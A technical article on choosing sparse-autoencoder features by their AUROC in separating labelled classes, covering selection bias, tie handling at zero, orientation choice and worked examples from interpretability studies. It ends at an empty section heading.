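# Choosing Interpretable Features by How Well They Separate Labelled Classes, and the Selection Bias That Follows

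## Learned features, labelled classes and the search for a match

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. One routine task starts from a concept that people have a word for, such as French text, a bird in a photograph or a noisy reading in a particle detector. The researcher has examples labelled as showing the concept (positives) or lacking it (negatives), and a list of features, which are quantities that a separate procedure has extracted from the network. There are usually thousands of features, all unnamed. The task is to find the feature that has high values on the positives and low values on the negatives. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, calls this the concept-to-feature task. The reverse task starts from a feature and looks for a concept that fits it.

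The usual method is to score every feature on how well it separates the two classes and keep the best. This takes little compute and nearly always finds a feature that scores well. It is harder to tell whether that feature separates the classes as well as its score suggests, because there are thousands of candidates and often only a small set of labels to judge them by.

### From neurons to sparse features

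As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Other models reduce a whole input to a single vector. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that uses 256 numbers to summarise each event in IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice.

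The simplest candidates for features are the network's individual neurons, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons, so any one neuron takes part in several concepts. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in the early layers of language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where single neurons fire on large collections of unrelated word sequences.

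Researchers have recently begun to disagree about how common the mixing is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) in one open language model have one main role. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find one dominant role in most neurons, but acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The search for a matching feature doesn't depend on who is right, because it works as well on neurons as on anything else. Most recent work, though, runs it on the output of a sparse autoencoder.

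A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of a great many. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector and $b_{\text{pre}}$ a learned offset. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, and the multiplication measures how far the input points along it. TopK keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. The result is $z$, a long list with one number per feature, called the feature's activation on that input. The decoder then rebuilds the input as $\hat{x}$ by adding up the decoder directions of the features that were kept, each scaled by its activation. Training adjusts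 the matrices to make the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small, and this objective has no term for whether features match concepts.

The neutrino study's SAE has a small dictionary (its full set of features). It turns each vector of 256 numbers into 1,024 feature values, about 16 of which are above zero on an average event, and the rebuilt vectors account for 99.4% of the variance in the originals. By comparison, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, has 16 million features.

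### One number per example

Labels usually apply to whole examples, but activations are often computed for each token. A 400-token passage labelled "French" has 400 activations for each feature. Pooling reduces these to a single value, most often by taking the maximum or the mean.

The choice between the maximum and the mean can change which of two passages scores higher. Suppose each passage has 400 tokens, and a feature activates at 8 on one token of the first and at 0.5 on a hundred tokens of the second, and is zero everywhere else. The first passage scores higher by the maximum (8 against 0.5), but the second scores higher by the mean (0.125 against 0.02). Other rules are also in use. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the N largest activations at each token and sums them over the text, and Baker averages over only the image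 patches inside the object's outline.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three language models. It pooled the models' raw activation vectors and trained a linear probe, a linear classifier, to predict the label from the result. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Reading only the last token, a common default, gave a mean AUROC of 0.7640, against 0.7799 for the best rule. The gap was wider, 0.042 to 0.113, on concepts of medium difficulty. The choice may well matter more for sparse features, since a feature that fires only on the word it tracks is zero at the last token of nearly every passage, but *PoolBench* didn't test this.

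Pooling also discards information. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging each neuron's activations over a French passage makes a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs look alike.

After pooling, the data form a table with one row per example and one column per feature, plus a column of labels. An invented miniature:

| Passage | French? | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
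|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| B | yes | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | no | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| E | no | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| F | no | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The three features have AUROCs of 0.56, 0.78 and 0.39, so Feature 2 ranks first. A real table has thousands of columns and sometimes little more than a few pages of rows.

### Score, rank, choose, report

The search has four steps.

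1. Score each column by how well it separates the labelled classes.
2. Rank the features by that score.
3. Choose the top one, or the top few.
4. Report a number for the choice.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the procedure in about its plainest form. A language model wrote examples for 500 concepts, 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. For each concept the researchers took every SAE feature's maximum over each example, computed its AUROC on the 144 labels and kept the highest. They then scored the chosen features on separate examples, which included some deliberately awkward negatives where a related word appears in the wrong sense. The mean AUROC there was 0.917. (The paper isn't consistent about pooling at this last stage: its methods section gives the maximum over tokens, its results section the mean.)

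Other studies use different scores. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks the feature with the largest difference in mean activation between the classes. *MAxBench* (2026) turns each feature into an on/off signal at nine thresholds and keeps its best Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement between two yes/no variables. Baker scores each feature by its share of the total activation on the concept's image regions minus its share on other objects' regions, then keeps the smallest set of top-scoring features on which a classifier does nearly as well as on all the features.

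Steps 1 and 4 use the labels directly. Steps 2 and 3 only sort a list and cut it, but their results still depend on the labels through step 1. This dependence is easy to overlook because the dictionary itself is learned without labels. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues fixed the size and sparsity of their dictionary on measures such as reconstruction quality, before using any concept labels. The 1,024 features therefore don't depend on the labels, but the claim that feature 640 tracks bright, clean events does, because they used labels to select that feature from the 1,024.

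Choosing a feature this way is supervised learning with a very small model. A linear probe on the neutrino vectors fits 256 weights and an offset to the labels, while the search fits only the feature's index. Gao and colleagues make this fitting explicit in their formula, which minimises a prediction error jointly over a weight, an offset and the index $i$. Fitting a single index can still overfit when there are thousands to choose from. If the same labels are used to choose the feature and to score it, the score will be too high on average, an excess known as selection bias.

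AxBench also gives a rough idea of how much the labels contribute. Its 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so each concept already had a feature that supposedly matched it. Those features had a mean AUROC of 0.695. Using 144 labelled examples to choose features from the same dictionaries raised the mean to 0.917, without any retraining. Part of that gap reflects poor descriptions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but it would still be odd to call 0.917 an unsupervised result when labels were used to choose the features.

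### Precursors in 2017 and 2023

The search for a match predates its use on SAEs. In *Autoencoder Node Saliency*, Fan (2017) trained an ordinary autoencoder with 256 hidden nodes on handwritten digits, without labels, then used the labels of two digits at a time to rank the nodes. Fan divided each node's activation range into bins, calculated the share of each class in every bin, and compared the result with an ideal in which one class fills the lower half of the range and the other fills the upper half. Training does not determine which class gets the high values, so Fan scored both directions and kept the better result.

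Lower scores were better. The top node for telling 0 from 1 scored 0.04, while the top node for telling 4 from 9, a pair that classifiers often confuse, scored 0.44. Fan then looked at the selected nodes on new digits, and the classes separated in much the same way. Fan tested a second autoencoder, trained on breast cancer gene data, on patients from a different source, which is a harder test. The node chosen for telling tumour from normal tissue still did so almost perfectly. Fan cites 2015 work by Tan and colleagues, who had used cross-validation to find the hidden nodes that best classified breast cancer samples.

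In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues studied the neurons of language models with sparse probes, which are linear probes allowed to use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, this is a search for the single best neuron. They ran the probes for over 100 labelled properties in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored them on held-out text. Later that year, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Gao and colleagues then ran a single-unit search like Gurnee's over SAE features instead of neurons.

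### Three uses of one ranking

People run this search for different reasons, and the reason decides which number should come out at step 4.

When the goal is to name a feature, what matters is that feature's own score on new labels, against negatives that rule out similar names. Feature 640 in the neutrino model separated bright, clean events from dim ones dominated by low-quality pulses, with an AUROC of 0.911 on events not used to choose it. Though high, this score doesn't settle the name, because the two classes differ in brightness as well as cleanliness. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore matched positives and negatives on pulse count, total charge and other possible confounders, which lowered the AUROC to 0.79. They also tested the feature on clean events alone, where it still separated bright from dim (AUROC 0.821), and named it "bright-clean" instead of "clean". Gurnee and colleagues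 give a simpler example: if the positives are politicians and the negatives are random words, a neuron for people in general can look like a politician neuron.

Others want to know whether a dictionary contains a concept at all, often to compare one SAE with another. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets for features that a good SAE ought to have, and recorded the best single feature's error on each. Only the best feature's score matters here, not which feature it is, and that score depends on how many features there were to choose from. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that larger dictionaries match human annotations better merely by offering more candidates, so they subtract the score that the same search gives for an untrained SAE with random weights. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares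 dictionaries on their best one or five units per class, picking those units on 50 training images per class and scoring them on a separate split.

A model may represent a concept even when the best-matching feature scores poorly. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, neither of which matches well alone. In the neutrino model, no final-layer feature tracked an event's depth in the ice, but an SAE on the second layer had one that did, with an AUROC of 0.986.

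The third use is to build a detector that flags the concept in new data. The feature's name doesn't matter for this use, and the score to report is its performance on data like those the detector will meet, alongside the scores of other detectors built from the same labels. Single features do worse than probes in that comparison. In AxBench a linear probe scored 0.940, the chosen SAE feature 0.917 and a classifier that only counted words 0.914. In the neutrino model a probe predicted large reconstruction errors with an AUROC of 0.925, and no single feature passed the tests set for that job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons without using labels, relying on their descriptions, their strongest examples and their effect on the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well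 than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

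## AUROC as a score for one feature

An AUROC such as the 0.917 in AxBench summarises how well a feature would work as a detector across all possible thresholds. At each threshold, the detector flags every example whose activation reaches it. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

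### From a curve to a count of pairs

Suppose a feature has activations of 5, 2, 0 and 0 on four positives, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 on four negatives. The threshold starts above 5 and moves down:

| Flag activations of at least | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines between these points make the curve. It rises along the left edge to 0.5, stays level until the false positive rate is 0.25, then slopes up to the top right corner. The area under the level stretch is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The sloped stretch is 0.75 wide and has an average height of 0.75, which adds 0.5625, so the AUROC is 0.6875. The long slope comes from the five examples at zero, since any threshold flags either all of them or none.

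The same number comes from the pairwise definition of AUROC. With $a^+$ for the activation on a random positive and $a^-$ for that on a random negative, the definition reads

$$\text{AUROC} = P(a^+ > a^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a^+ = a^-).$$

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The positives at 5 and 2 are each higher than all four negatives, which gives 8 points. Each positive at 0 is lower than the negative at 1 and ties with the other three, which gives 1.5 points each. The total is 11 points out of 16, or 0.6875.

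The two methods agree because the area under the curve can be divided into vertical strips of equal width, one per negative. Without ties, the height of each strip is the share of positives with a higher activation than that negative, so the total area is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher activation. Where positives and negatives tie, the curve slopes across the tied negatives' strips, so on average half of the tied positives count towards a strip's height.

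Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, building on earlier work in signal detection. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). They compared every abnormal scan with every normal one, scoring the pair 1 if the abnormal scan had the higher rating, ½ if the ratings tied and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.893, exactly the area under the ROC curve when its points are joined by straight lines.

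The count of points, 11 in the small example, is a much older quantity, the Mann–Whitney U statistic. With $n_1$ positives and $n_2$ negatives, AUROC is $U/(n_1 n_2)$. Software rarely compares all the pairs, because ranks give the same answer faster. Sort all the examples from lowest to highest, add up the ranks of the positives to get $R$, and subtract the smallest total that $n_1$ examples could have:

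$$U = R - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}.$$

In the example, the five zeros occupy ranks 1 to 5, so each takes the average rank, 3. The activations 1, 2 and 5 take ranks 6, 7 and 8. The positives' ranks add up to 3 + 3 + 7 + 8 = 21, and 21 − 10 = 11.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the identity fails if tied examples all take the lowest rank in their group instead of the average. Here that mistake would give $U = 7$ and a score of 0.4375, so a feature that tends to be higher on the positives would appear to be lower on them. Few values tie in ordinary statistics, but a sparse feature's activations tie at zero on most examples.

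### What the score leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the activations. Doubling them, squaring them or taking the logarithm of one plus each of them leaves it unchanged. If the 5 in the example were 500, the AUROC would still be 0.6875, but the difference between the class means would rise from 1.5 to about 125. This makes AUROC convenient for ranking thousands of features whose typical activations differ in size. It also means that positives at 0.001 and 50 count equally when compared with a negative at 0.

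This holds for rescaling after pooling. Rescaling token activations before taking their maximum also leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the same token still has the largest activation. With mean pooling, though, taking logarithms first can change which of two passages scores higher.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, give an example of this property in a test of SAEs as label detectors. As a baseline, they searched the coordinates of the model's own activations for the best detector. Three versions of this baseline, which differed only in how they scaled each coordinate, got identical AUROCs. An SAE can therefore do better only by combining coordinates, but the best raw coordinate beat the average score of the SAEs' chosen features in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838. The settings overlap because they come from nine pairs of model and task,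 each tested at two levels of sparsity.

AUROC also doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* so that they could compare probes without setting a threshold for each one. However, quite different features can have the same AUROC. A feature that fires on half the positives and no negatives has an AUROC of 0.75, and so does one that fires at a constant strength on all the positives and half the negatives. As a detector, the first would raise no false alarms but miss half the positives, while the second would catch every positive but raise many false alarms.

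AUROC doesn't depend on the class proportions, as Bradley (1997) noted in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*. Replacing each negative in the small example with ten copies gives 110 points out of 160 pairs, which is again 0.6875.

### High AUROC, low precision

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly positive, and unlike AUROC, it depends on the class proportions. For example, a binary feature that is on for 90% of positives and 5% of negatives has an AUROC of 0.925. In a test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it flags 900 positives and 50 negatives, so its precision is about 95%.

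Now suppose the concept appears in 1% of real text. Among 100,000 passages, the feature flags 900 of the 1,000 positives, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 negatives. Precision falls to 900/5,850, or about 15%, although the feature behaves exactly as before and its AUROC is still 0.925. A formula in McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, makes the dependence explicit:

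$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{negative}) \times \text{false positive rate}}{P(\text{flagged})}$$

With the numbers above, that is 1 − (0.99 × 0.05)/0.0585 = 0.154.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts against AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports that several researchers advise against using it when one class is rare, and that many recommend the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) instead. The guide argues that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else, not because AUROC overstates performance. McDermott and colleagues prove that AUROC treats all false positives alike, whereas AUPRC penalises them more heavily near the top of the ranking.

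A score that doesn't change with the class proportions, such as AUROC, seems better for naming a feature or comparing dictionaries, because the proportions usually reflect how someone assembled the dataset. Anyone who wants a detector needs to know its precision at the rate of positives they expect to encounter, which AUROC can't provide.

### How far chance moves the score

A feature unrelated to the labels has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but its AUROC in any one sample will be somewhat higher or lower. The size of this scatter is easy to calculate when there are no ties. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives the null hypothesis as the score having the same distribution in both classes. The positives are then equally likely to hold any set of $n_1$ ranks out of the $N = n_1 + n_2$.

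One rank drawn at random from 1 to $N$ has a variance of $(N^2-1)/12$. The sum of $n_1$ ranks drawn without replacement has $n_1$ times that variance, multiplied by $n_2/(N-1)$ because each draw uses up a rank. This simplifies to $n_1 n_2 (N+1)/12$, the variance of $U$ that *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives. Dividing $U$ by $n_1 n_2$ turns it into AUROC, so the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is

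$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}.$$

Some values:

| Positives | Negatives | Null standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 |
| 72 | 72 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.041 |

The second row uses the size of AxBench's training sets. Extra negatives help little once positives are the scarce class. In the last row, a hundred times as many negatives reduce the scatter by less than a third. Ties at zero make the true scatter smaller than this formula gives, and *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) includes a correction for them.

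With 50 examples per class, a feature unrelated to the labels scores between about 0.39 and 0.61 roughly 95% of the time. That range applies to a single feature chosen in advance, and the best of thousands of unrelated features will usually fall well outside it. *VFUSE* (2026), which searched protein models for features linked to virulence, computed an AUROC and a Mann–Whitney test for each of 12,288 features, so it had to correct for the number of tests.

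A feature can have an AUROC of 0.5 and still be related to the label, because AUROC measures only whether one class tends to have higher activations than the other. For example, if the two positives have activations of 0 and 2 and both negatives have 1, the AUROC is 0.5, even though the classes have no values in common.

### Intervals for a feature fixed in advance

The null standard deviation helps to judge whether a feature is related to the labels. It is usually too large for an interval around a high score, because scores near 1 tend to vary less. In Hanley and McNeil's CT example, the null standard deviation would be 0.056, but the standard error they calculated at an AUROC of 0.893 was 0.032, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.96.

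A common method for computing such an interval comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It gives each positive a score equal to the share of negatives below it, with ties counting half. In the small example these scores are 1, 1, 0.375 and 0.375. Each negative likewise gets the share of positives above it, which gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. Both lists average 0.6875, the AUROC. The variance of each list, divided by its length, estimates that class's contribution to the uncertainty. The square root of the sum of the two contributions is the standard error, 0.19. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 1.06. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit is a sign that eight examples are too few for the method. DeLong and colleagues developed it to compare areas measured on the same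 cases, so it also suits comparing two features scored on the same examples.

The bootstrap is the main alternative. It resamples the positives and negatives separately, with replacement, recalculates the AUROC a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results (the percentile interval). A variant called BCa adjusts for bias and skew. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), BCa intervals contained the true value more often than percentile intervals at all nine sample sizes tested. That AUC was averaged over several classes, so the result may not hold exactly for a single feature.

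These methods assume that the examples are independent. Ten passages from one article carry less information than ten from different articles, so an interval computed as if they were independent will be too narrow. The methods also assume that the feature was chosen in advance, so they don't correct for selection bias.

### Scores below 0.5 and the choice of orientation

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the feature tends to be higher on the negatives. A feature that scores 0.1 separates the classes as well as one that scores 0.9, but in the opposite direction, because reversing the order of the activations turns any score $A$ into $1 - A$. A feature's orientation is the choice of whether high or low activation indicates the positive class.

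Sometimes the research question determines the orientation. Someone looking for a French feature wants one that fires on French, not one that fires on everything except French. Wu and colleagues fixed the orientation this way in AxBench by keeping the feature with the highest AUROC. In other cases, either direction would do, and the researcher uses the data to choose the orientation by taking the larger of $A$ and $1 - A$.

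Taking the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC is a form of selection, even with only one feature. The result can't be below 0.5, so its average for an unrelated feature is above 0.5. That average is about 0.546 with 50 examples per class and about 0.515 with 500. In a search, choosing each feature's direction this way can also change the ranking. In the miniature table of French passages, Feature 3 has an AUROC of 0.39 and ranks last of three, but reversing its direction gives 0.61, which puts it ahead of Feature 1 at 0.56.

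Software can choose the direction without the user noticing. By default, pROC, a package for calculating ROC curves in the programming language R, chooses it by comparing the medians of the two groups. Its *Frequently asked questions* page gives this as the reason that users who shuffle or resample their data find AUROCs above 0.5 on average, and advises setting the direction explicitly whenever resampling. Comparing medians also gives no information about direction when a sparse feature is zero on most examples of both classes, because both medians are then zero.

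Xiao and Wilson chose a feature and its sign together on 600 texts. They then calculated the AUROC on 1,200 other texts, so neither choice could inflate the final score.

### The selectivity score for butterfly traits

Letting the data choose the orientation makes more sense when neither class is the natural positive, as in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025). The butterfly species *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look so alike that some of their subspecies are almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by a few subtle traits. The researchers tested whether a search over SAE features would rediscover those traits from subspecies labels alone.

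They trained SAEs on activations from the vision model DINOv3 for about 24,800 *Heliconius* images. Each image was a grid of 384 patches, and they pooled each feature by taking its maximum over the patches. Then, for three pairs of mimics, they ranked the features by a score they call selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

This is AUROC rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and perfect separation in either direction becomes 1. AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 0.8, and the 0.6875 from the small example gives 0.375. Without the absolute value, it would be the Gini coefficient, which *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) defines as $2\,\text{AUROC} - 1$.

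A co-author who specialises in *Heliconius* wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair and judged whether each matched a known diagnostic trait:

| Mimic pair (*erato* / *melpomene*) | Matches in top five | Trait matched |
|---|---|---|
| *cyrbia* / *cythera* | 3 | Fringe of the hindwing |
| *lativitta* / *malleti* | 5 | Black bar or striping on the hindwing |
| *notabilis* / *plesseni* | 4 | Position of the red forewing patch |

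The top feature matched a known trait in all three pairs. The expert judged the rest fairly strictly. Two features for the first pair may track the shape of the red forewing patch, but the expert didn't count them because their activation was too diffuse to interpret. The remaining feature in the third pair responded to a white forewing patch that is not well documented as a diagnostic trait. The ranking also revealed a labelling error, as the image labelled *melpomene* with the highest activation on one of the top features was an *erato*.

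The twelve matches out of fifteen cover only three traits, one per pair. The top-five lists included features from several SAEs trained with different settings, so some of the matches may be the same feature learned more than once.

The selectivity values are hard to interpret on their own because Beattie and colleagues don't give the number of images per subspecies and ranked the features without holding any images out. They describe a selectivity of 0 as chance-level separation, but because selectivity is an absolute value, features unrelated to subspecies average more than 0. With 20 images per subspecies and no ties, for instance, the average would be about 0.15.

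The expert's judgement is better evidence, because knowledge of the diagnostic traits came from decades of fieldwork, not from the ranking. But the expert annotated only the top five features for each pair, so nobody knows how many features from the middle of the ranking would also have matched a known trait.

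## Sparse activations: ties at zero, rare features and other scores

In the small example, five of the eight activations were zero, and sparse features are often zero on an even larger share of examples. If a feature is zero on 95% of the examples in each class, about 90% of the positive-negative pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half a point. We can see what the remaining pairs contribute by splitting AUROC into how often the feature fires on each class and how strongly it fires when it does.

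### Firing and strength

Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of the positives and a share $q$ of the negatives. Pick one positive and one negative at random. There are four possible outcomes:

| Positive | Negative | Share of pairs | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | zero | $p(1-q)$ | 1 |
| zero | fires | $(1-p)q$ | 0 |
| zero | zero | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | ½ |
| fires | fires | $pq$ | $a$ |

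Here $a$ is the AUROC among the pairs in which both fire. Multiplying each share by its points, adding up and collecting terms gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q) + pq\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

In the small example, $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.25$ and $a = 1$, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.6875, as before. *Truncated Rank-Based Tests for Two-Part Models with Excessive Zeros* (Wang, Chen and Li, 2021) has a formula with the same two terms. The paper compares amounts of gut bacteria between groups of patients, and those data are also mostly zeros.

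The factor $pq$ makes strength almost irrelevant for a rare feature. If a feature fires on 5% of each class, and always more strongly on the positives, its AUROC is only 0.501. If a feature fires on every example, its AUROC equals $a$ and depends only on strength. The two terms can also cancel. In the earlier example with positives at 0 and 2 and both negatives at 1, the feature fires less often on the positives but more strongly, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

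*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the firing term alone to find features that distinguish "known" players, films, songs and cities, which a language model can state correct facts about, from "unknown" ones. It scores each feature by $p - q$, its firing rate on one class minus its rate on the other. When strength carries no information ($a = ½$), this ranks features exactly as AUROC does. A feature that fires on every entity, but more strongly on the known ones, would score zero. The paper also excludes features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens, which would remove many such features anyway.

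The shares $p$ and $q$ are measured on examples after pooling, which can make a sparse feature dense. A feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens is above zero somewhere in 98% of 400-token passages. The choice between maximum and mean pooling can change $a$ but not $p$ or $q$, because both methods give a value above zero whenever any token's activation is above zero.

### A ceiling for rare features

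A feature that fires on 10% of the positives and on no negatives has perfect precision but an AUROC of only 0.55. If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of the positives, its AUROC is at most $(1+p)/2$, which it reaches when it never fires on negatives. To score 0.9, a feature has to fire on at least 80% of the positives.

Features like this are common when the label is broader than the feature. Gao and colleagues mention one that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". If every use of "stop" were labelled positive, this feature would have perfect precision but poor recall, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5. That score fairly reflects how well the feature detects "stop" but is a poor guide to whether it has a clear meaning, so a search by AUROC would probably miss it.

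Other scoring methods penalize rare features less than AUROC does. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) used a logistic regression to predict sentiment from 512 features, then scored each feature based on that model. The top feature scored 1.553 and fired on 74% of inputs, but one that fired on only 5.2% still scored 1.289. If the two classes were the same size, the second feature's AUROC would be at most about 0.55.

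### Ties broken by row order

Software can easily lose the half point for a tie. A sorting routine has to put equal values in some order, and if the code then numbers the sorted rows 1, 2, 3, ..., tied examples get different ranks. In the earlier example, the positives are {5, 2, 0, 0} and the negatives are {1, 0, 0, 0}. If the positives' zeros rank above the negatives' zeros, each positive at zero wins three pairs that should have been ties. The total rises from 11 points to 14, and the AUROC from 0.6875 to 0.875. If they rank below, the total is 8 and the AUROC is 0.5.

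In general the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-q)$, upward or downward, so it is largest for the features that fire least. A feature that never fires should score 0.5, but breaking ties this way gives it a score of 0 or 1, which looks like perfect separation.

This happened in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026), a study of ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit. Agate trained an SAE with 65,536 features on an image model, then searched in each of six groups of pictures for features that separate unambiguous pictures of one reading from those of the other, for example 26 ducks from 27 rabbits. More than 99% of the SAE's outputs were zero, and the code ranked them with NumPy's `argsort`, which Agate describes as a stable sort, meaning that it leaves tied rows in their original order. The first class always occupied the earlier rows, so its zeros got the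 lower ranks.

As a result, 9,551 to 14,636 features per group appeared selective for the second class, compared with 121 to 297 for the first. Agate calls them phantom features. Those that passed the later steps of the search had activations near zero on the images they supposedly matched.

Agate's final analysis kept features with an AUROC of at least 0.85. By the formula, when ties are broken by row order, any feature unrelated to the label passes that threshold in the favoured direction, and so becomes a phantom, if it fires on fewer than about 16% of the images. The leave-one-out filter in that analysis would not have helped, because removing one image leaves the others in the same order.

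Agate fixed the error with one line of code that switched to average ranks, using SciPy's `rankdata` function with its method set to "average". The imbalance between the two classes then disappeared. A quick way to catch the error is to score a column of zeros and check that the result is exactly 0.5. This is faster than looking at the images that activate each feature most, which Agate describes as the only way to catch it.

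Another mistake is to give ties no credit. The formula printed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the pairs in which the positive is strictly higher. If the formula is taken literally, a feature that fires on 10% of positives and no negatives would score 0.1 instead of 0.55. Their code may well count ties correctly, as standard library functions do.

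### Rare features scatter less

Ties also change how far chance can move the score. The null standard deviation given earlier assumed that all the activations were different. If $t$ of the $N$ examples are tied at zero and the rest are all different, it becomes

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{12\,n_1 n_2}\left(N + 1 - \frac{t^3 - t}{N(N-1)}\right)}.$$

For 50 positives and 50 negatives:

| Examples at zero | Null standard deviation | Highest possible AUROC |
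|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.041 | 0.70 |
| 95 | 0.022 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.51 |

The large-sample approximation in Wang and colleagues also gives 0.022 for 95 zeros. When few examples are above zero, the scatter is roughly proportional to the square root of their share.

In a search, this favours dense features, even those unrelated to the label. About one in 200 of those reaches an AUROC of 0.65 by chance, whereas a feature that fires on only five of the 100 examples can't reach it. So noise near the top of an AUROC ranking will tend to come from dense features rather than rare ones.

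For the same reason, two features with the same AUROC may not be equally strong evidence of a relationship with the label. A feature that fires five times, all on positives, has an AUROC of 0.55, and chance alone would put all five on positives about 2.8% of the time. A dense feature would reach 0.60 by chance about 4% of the time, so the lower score is slightly better evidence. With sparse activations, AUROC and the Mann–Whitney test, both of which *VFUSE* used, can therefore rank features differently. The test's usual normal approximation is unreliable for very rare features, giving 1.1% instead of 2.8% for the feature that fires five times.

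### Tests designed for many zeros

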